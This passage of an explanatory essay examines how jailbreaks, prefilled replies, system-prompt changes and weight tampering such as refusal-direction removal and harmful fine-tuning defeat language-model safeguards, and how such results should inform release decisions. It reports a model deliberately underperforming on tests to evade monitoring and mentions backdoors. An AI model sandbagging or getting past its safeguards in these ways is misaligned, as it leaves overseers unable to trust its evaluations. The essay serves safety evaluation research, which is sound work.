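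For example, a defence called SEAM trains a model so that learning from harmful text damages its general ability, which makes fine-tuning self-defeating. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed the refusal direction from the weights by direct calculation, without fine-tuning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, this raised the share of harmful answers from at most 2% to between 73% and 96% on three sets of requests.

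These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack succeeded, which gives an automated judge many chances to make a mistake. But a single version chosen in advance still reached 58% and 84% on two of the three sets, so judging errors can't explain most of the effect. The results for TAR are less clear because, on one set of requests, the full attack's success rate is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another.

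Removing the refusal direction is also a form of tampering, so this study mainly shows that one tampering attack failing doesn't predict that another will fail. Kuo and colleagues also tried an attack that changes only the text, in which they prefilled the reply with a compliant opening. This added 4 to 9 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model with SEAM, and 17 points on a 3-billion-parameter version, from 3% to 20%.

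Stronger manipulation of the text seems to work better. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* combined a malicious system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) with a prefilled reply. It found substantially more harmful answers in tests on three models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence like SEAM. So a defence can make fine-tuning fail while leaving the model open to text-based attacks. The evidence for this is still thinner than the evidence that better tampering defeats tamper-resistant models.

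### What an average can hide

Even a well-tuned attack on an honest model can miss a weakness that appears only on certain inputs. Che and colleagues use universal attacks, which make it harder for an attack to dictate the model's answer but can miss such weaknesses and so understate the risk.

Let hᵢ(p) be the harm on request i after change p, and let n be the number of requests. A universal attack looks for

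the maximum over p of (1/n) Σ hᵢ(p),

while an attacker who can choose a new change for each request can reach

(1/n) Σ (the maximum over p of hᵢ(p)).

The success rate with a separate change for each request is never lower than the rate with one change for all requests, and it can be much higher. Suppose there are three requests, and breaking each one takes a different change. A universal attack applies the same change to all three, so even a perfect search breaks only one and scores 33%. A person who writes a separate prompt for each request could break all three.

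Attacking every request separately would solve this problem, but averaging the results could still hide a serious failure. If a model refuses 199 requests under every attack and fully answers the 200th, its average is 0.5%. That looks excellent even if the 200th request is the only one whose answer could help someone cause mass harm. An average can also hide a language in which the safeguards never work. If 5% of the test requests are in that language, the average can be as low as 5%, and if the test contains only English, it can be zero. Che and colleagues found no sign of this weakness when they tried translated requests against their models.

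Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to read near chance. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

k + 0.25(1 − k).

A model with 28% accuracy might know 4% of the answers (40 questions on a test of 1,000), or it might know none and have been a little lucky. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would help distinguish these cases, because a model that knows an answer should keep choosing it when its letter changes.

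#### The same attack in a different conversation

The text that precedes a request can also change the result. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, took finished jailbreak prompts and changed only the system prompt. They used five personality descriptions, such as conscientious or outgoing, none of which mentioned safety. They tested seven open-weight models with three prompt attacks on 50 harmful requests.

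The largest change was on Llama-2-7B, where an attack that succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) under the default setting succeeded on 29 (58%) when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. The prompts could also make a model safer. Another attack succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B by default, but on only 2% under one of the personalities. Without a jailbreak, every model refused every request in all six settings, so a test with plain requests would have shown no difference between them.

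In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it was by default. If the default were no different from the other five settings, about 17 or 18 combinations would show this pattern by chance, because the default would come out highest only one time in six. Small differences also mean little with 50 requests. But chance can't plausibly turn 1 success into 29, and the attackers had developed their prompts under the default setting, where one would expect them to work best.

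No personality consistently made attacks more successful. The description that raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points raised a second attack's by 4 and had no effect on a third's. Ordinary role instructions that people share online had similar effects. On Llama-2-13B, the default success rate was 14%. Asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised it by 50 points, while asking for a performance engineer lowered it by 10. An evaluator therefore can't find the worst setting once and reuse it for every model and attack.

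Park and colleagues didn't tamper with the models, so their study doesn't show whether a tampering score would have covered these failures. Their measurements of the activations give some reason to think it might. They found a direction that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and each setting's average position along it correlated with the attack's success rate at 0.94. That figure is inflated because they used the same settings to find the direction. On the role instructions, which they hadn't used, the correlation was 0.61. If system prompts weaken a model by pushing its activations away from refusal, a tampering attack that removes refusal altogether may weaken the model more than any of those prompts do.

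Researchers could easily make the comparison by running a latent-space attack on Llama-2-7B under the default system prompt and scoring it on the same 50 requests. A score above 58% would mean that the usual test had accounted for this weakness, whereas at 10% it would have missed most of it. Repeating the attack under the other five system prompts would show whether the tampering score also depends on the system prompt. Longer conversations would need a separate test, because Park and colleagues varied only the system prompt, and the multi-turn attack Cascade has shown that several messages can be more effective than one.

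## How can an evaluator use the estimate in a safety decision?

A developer who has run both prompt and tampering attacks on a model still has to decide whether to release it, and with which safeguards. Let c be the level of harm the developer considers unacceptable, and let L and T again be the results of the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack.

If L is at least c, the prompt tests have already shown that the model alone is not safe enough. If L and T are both below c, the tampering result gives some reassurance about untried prompts. If L is below c and T is above it, the decision is hard because an untried prompt might or might not reach c. With c at 50% on WMDP-Bio, seven of the eight best unlearned models of Che and colleagues fall into this third case.

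### Casper's proposal

In his 2025 talk, Casper proposes that resistance to few-shot fine-tuning, which uses only a small number of examples, can be the basis of a *safety case* for closed models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. His argument starts from the observations that fine-tuning easily breaks current models, since even the best defences withstand only dozens of examples, and that it elicits a harmful capability at least as well as any other method.

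The safety case depends on whether fine-tuning would reveal any harmful capability that a prompt could reach. If it would, and it reveals none, then prompts can't reach one either. Hardly any model could pass this test today, which is why Casper wants researchers to work on tamper resistance.

#### Do all models fail?

The first observation is well supported. All 21 models in *TamperBench* gave harmful answers after at least one attack. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

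Evaluators therefore have to state in the safety case how much fine-tuning the model resisted, such as 50 steps on 400 passages, and explain why that amount is enough. For an open-weight model, they can choose the amount by estimating how much fine-tuning real attackers could do. Users of a closed model usually can't fine-tune it, so evaluators have to base the amount on how much fine-tuning it took to match prompt attacks on similar models.

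Models that never learned the hazardous material may be an exception. In another talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reports that removing biohazard information from the training data made a model about ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as earlier post-training methods did. But filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the models did about as well on biology as a comparable model without that reduction.

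Filtering can also make a tampering score too low. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. An attacker could paste the missing papers into the prompt, but a short fine-tuning run on other text would not teach the model what they contain. An evaluator could cover this case by giving the tampered model the same papers.

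#### Does fine-tuning find everything?

The second observation is less secure, since fine-tuning did not reliably match the multi-turn attack Cascade and can miss encrypted backdoors completely.

A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. This makes a low score from prompts alone harder to trust and gives evaluators another reason to fine-tune. But the experiments with password-locked models showed that fine-tuning may recover only part of a hidden ability when good example answers are missing.

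Resistance to fine-tuning can therefore support a safety case for an ordinary model, but the case also needs tests of long conversations and some assurance that nobody sabotaged the model.

### Why a low result is more informative

An invented example shows how differently high and low scores affect the estimate of risk. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 models become dangerous when given the right prompt, and that no prompt makes the other 500 dangerous. When tampered with, 98% of the vulnerable models and 90% of the safe ones get a high score.

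A high score raises the probability that a model is vulnerable from 50% to only 52%, because 490 vulnerable models and 450 safe ones score high. A low score reduces the probability to 17%, because 10 vulnerable models and 50 safe ones score low.

A low score may no longer be reassuring if developers train their models against the test. Vulnerable models might then score low 10% of the time instead of 2%. In that case, 50 vulnerable models and 50 safe ones would score low, and the probability that a low-scoring model is vulnerable would be back at 50%. Evaluators therefore need several kinds of strong attack, including some that the developer did not train against.

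Nearly all current models score high, so the test rarely identifies one that is safe from prompts. It is more useful for deciding how far to trust the suppression of a dangerous capability. If a few steps of fine-tuning restore the capability, it was probably there all along, and the developer should plan for the suppression to fail. The developer could add filters, protect the weights from theft, or not release them.

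The test can also show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a model can't give much help with a weapon even after fine-tuning has removed its refusals, it matters less whether a prompt can get past them. To show this, evaluators need to measure what the model can do after the attack and compare it with c, not just measure how much the attack restored.

### The model and the system around it

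The model is one part of a closed chatbot. The company may also filter prompts and answers, monitor conversations, and ban accounts. A test on the weights does not measure the effect of these safeguards.

Filters can only reduce what prompts achieve. If Xₛ is the set of prompts that get a reply past the filters, then

the maximum of h(f, x) over x in Xₛ ≤ V(f),

because Xₛ is part of the full set of prompts X. A cautious estimate for the model is therefore also cautious for the filtered system, provided that the system adds no new abilities. A web browser or other tool can add some, so the evaluator should give the tampered model the same tools.

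Two versions of Claude show how much the system around a model can matter. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for use by the general public, while only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5. A tampering test on the weights would give both the same score. But when someone using Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps asks for help with hacking, a filter normally passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a full assessment of Fable 5 would also need an estimate for Opus 4.8.

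OpenAI similarly runs its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the filters that protect the public version. Because these tests measure the model alone, their results would be directly comparable with a tampering score. In one test, an attacker gets n attempts over several messages, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help.

Account bans can reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who gets 20 attempts before a ban has a 2% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% for one who gets 1,000. The tampering score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much the bans help.

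Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, whereas evaluators can judge a closed model as the company deploys it.

### How developers estimate the worst case

Before deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

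The researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another in hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

Testing only the released model would not have been enough. On one biology test, it scored 0 because it refused to answer, but the version trained in biology scored above the expert level of about 20%.

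OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average.

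The extra training in hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

#### What these studies imply about prompts

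Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what attackers could do with the weights, so they taught the model new skills. The improvement in biology therefore overstates what a prompt could draw out of the original model. The training data included the WMDP biology questions, so a high WMDP-Bio score after training would not be evidence of what the original model knew.

The version trained only to stop refusing is a better guide to what prompts can elicit. Wallace and colleagues used a similar version of o3 to estimate what attackers could get from the closed model, either by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. They call this an "upper-bound proxy", but "conservative estimate" is more accurate, because a good prompt can still raise the score of a model that isn't refusing, as it did for the original Llama 3 model on WMDP-Bio.

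"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much releasing it would add to existing risks. The paper found only a small increase in biological risk, but it fine-tuned none of the other models and so underestimated what they could do. It warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little. A developer therefore needs a fixed threshold c as well as a comparison with models that are already available.

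#### Practice since then

Tse and colleagues wrote their 2026 framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Under the framework, a developer may release the weights fully only if the risk from modified versions is also broadly acceptable. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the risk is at a middle level, and suspend the release if the risk is higher.

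The framework overstates what tampering tests can do when it describes them as giving "tighter upper bounds" on the worst case. A developer who takes the phrase literally could treat a failed attack as proof of safety.

Developers have not always run such tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its pre-release testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks. Outside testers can sometimes use models whose safeguards someone has already removed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point included two such models among the 27 it tested, to represent the worst case. It describes its other results, which came from single questions without jailbreaks, as lower bounds.

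### What outside evaluators can do

Outside evaluators usually can't run the tampering test on closed models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often give them only *black-box* access, so they can send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of output tokens. Only *white-box* access allows evaluators to compute gradients and fine-tune the model.

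Outside evaluators are also short of time. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That might be enough for a short fine-tuning attack, but it leaves little time to find out why an attack failed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues match black-box access to the code's term "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access to "more innovative" methods. On this reading, a company could follow best practice without letting outsiders tamper with its model.

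Access can also depend on the company's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

A company can allow part of the test without sharing its weights. It can let evaluators send prompts to a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, as Anthropic says it may do for outside testers. It could also run fine-tuning jobs that evaluators design, through an interface that hides the weights. The evaluators would then choose the attack but would still have to trust the company to run it correctly.

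An evaluator can also review the company's own work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the gpt-oss study using a draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from another fine-tuned model. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. As a result, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance and added training data that better matched that test.

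However, OpenAI did not tell METR what results would count as High capability. It said only that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. METR could therefore help improve T but could not check c. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's account before publication.

### Reporting a result

Suppose a developer wants to offer the model with representation rerouting (RR) as a closed chatbot and, before testing, has set the threshold c at 50% on WMDP-Bio. This threshold is hypothetical because nobody has established what score on this test makes a model dangerous. The other entries come from Che and colleagues' study.

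| Item | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 70% before unlearning, 26% after |
| General ability | 1 point lower than before unlearning |
| Prompt attacks | 28% for the best of five, each using one addition for all questions |
| Tampering attacks | 66% for the best of six |
| Tampering settings | Fine-tuning for 1 to 50 steps on 64 to 400 passages; capped changes to embeddings and to layer 5; pruning of 15% of weights |
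| Record on comparable models | Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models, and an unfamiliar attack on 60 of 65; all are closely related |
| Not covered | Conversations, prompts written for a single question, added documents or tools, and the chatbot's filters |

The evaluator can conclude that prompts can raise accuracy to at least 28%, and that much of the hazardous knowledge is probably still in the weights. For planning, the evaluator can reasonably assume that a single prompt might reach 66%. The results don't show that any prompt will reach 66%, or that none will exceed it.

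The 50% threshold lies between the two scores, so the unlearning alone does not justify release. The developer would have to show that the filters and monitoring would still keep users safe if the unlearning failed, or find a better unlearning method and repeat the tests.

If c were 70% instead, both scores would be below it, but the tampering score by only 4 points. Before relying on such a narrow margin, the evaluator should also run the prompt attacks on the fine-tuned copy, since combining the two might raise the score to 70%.
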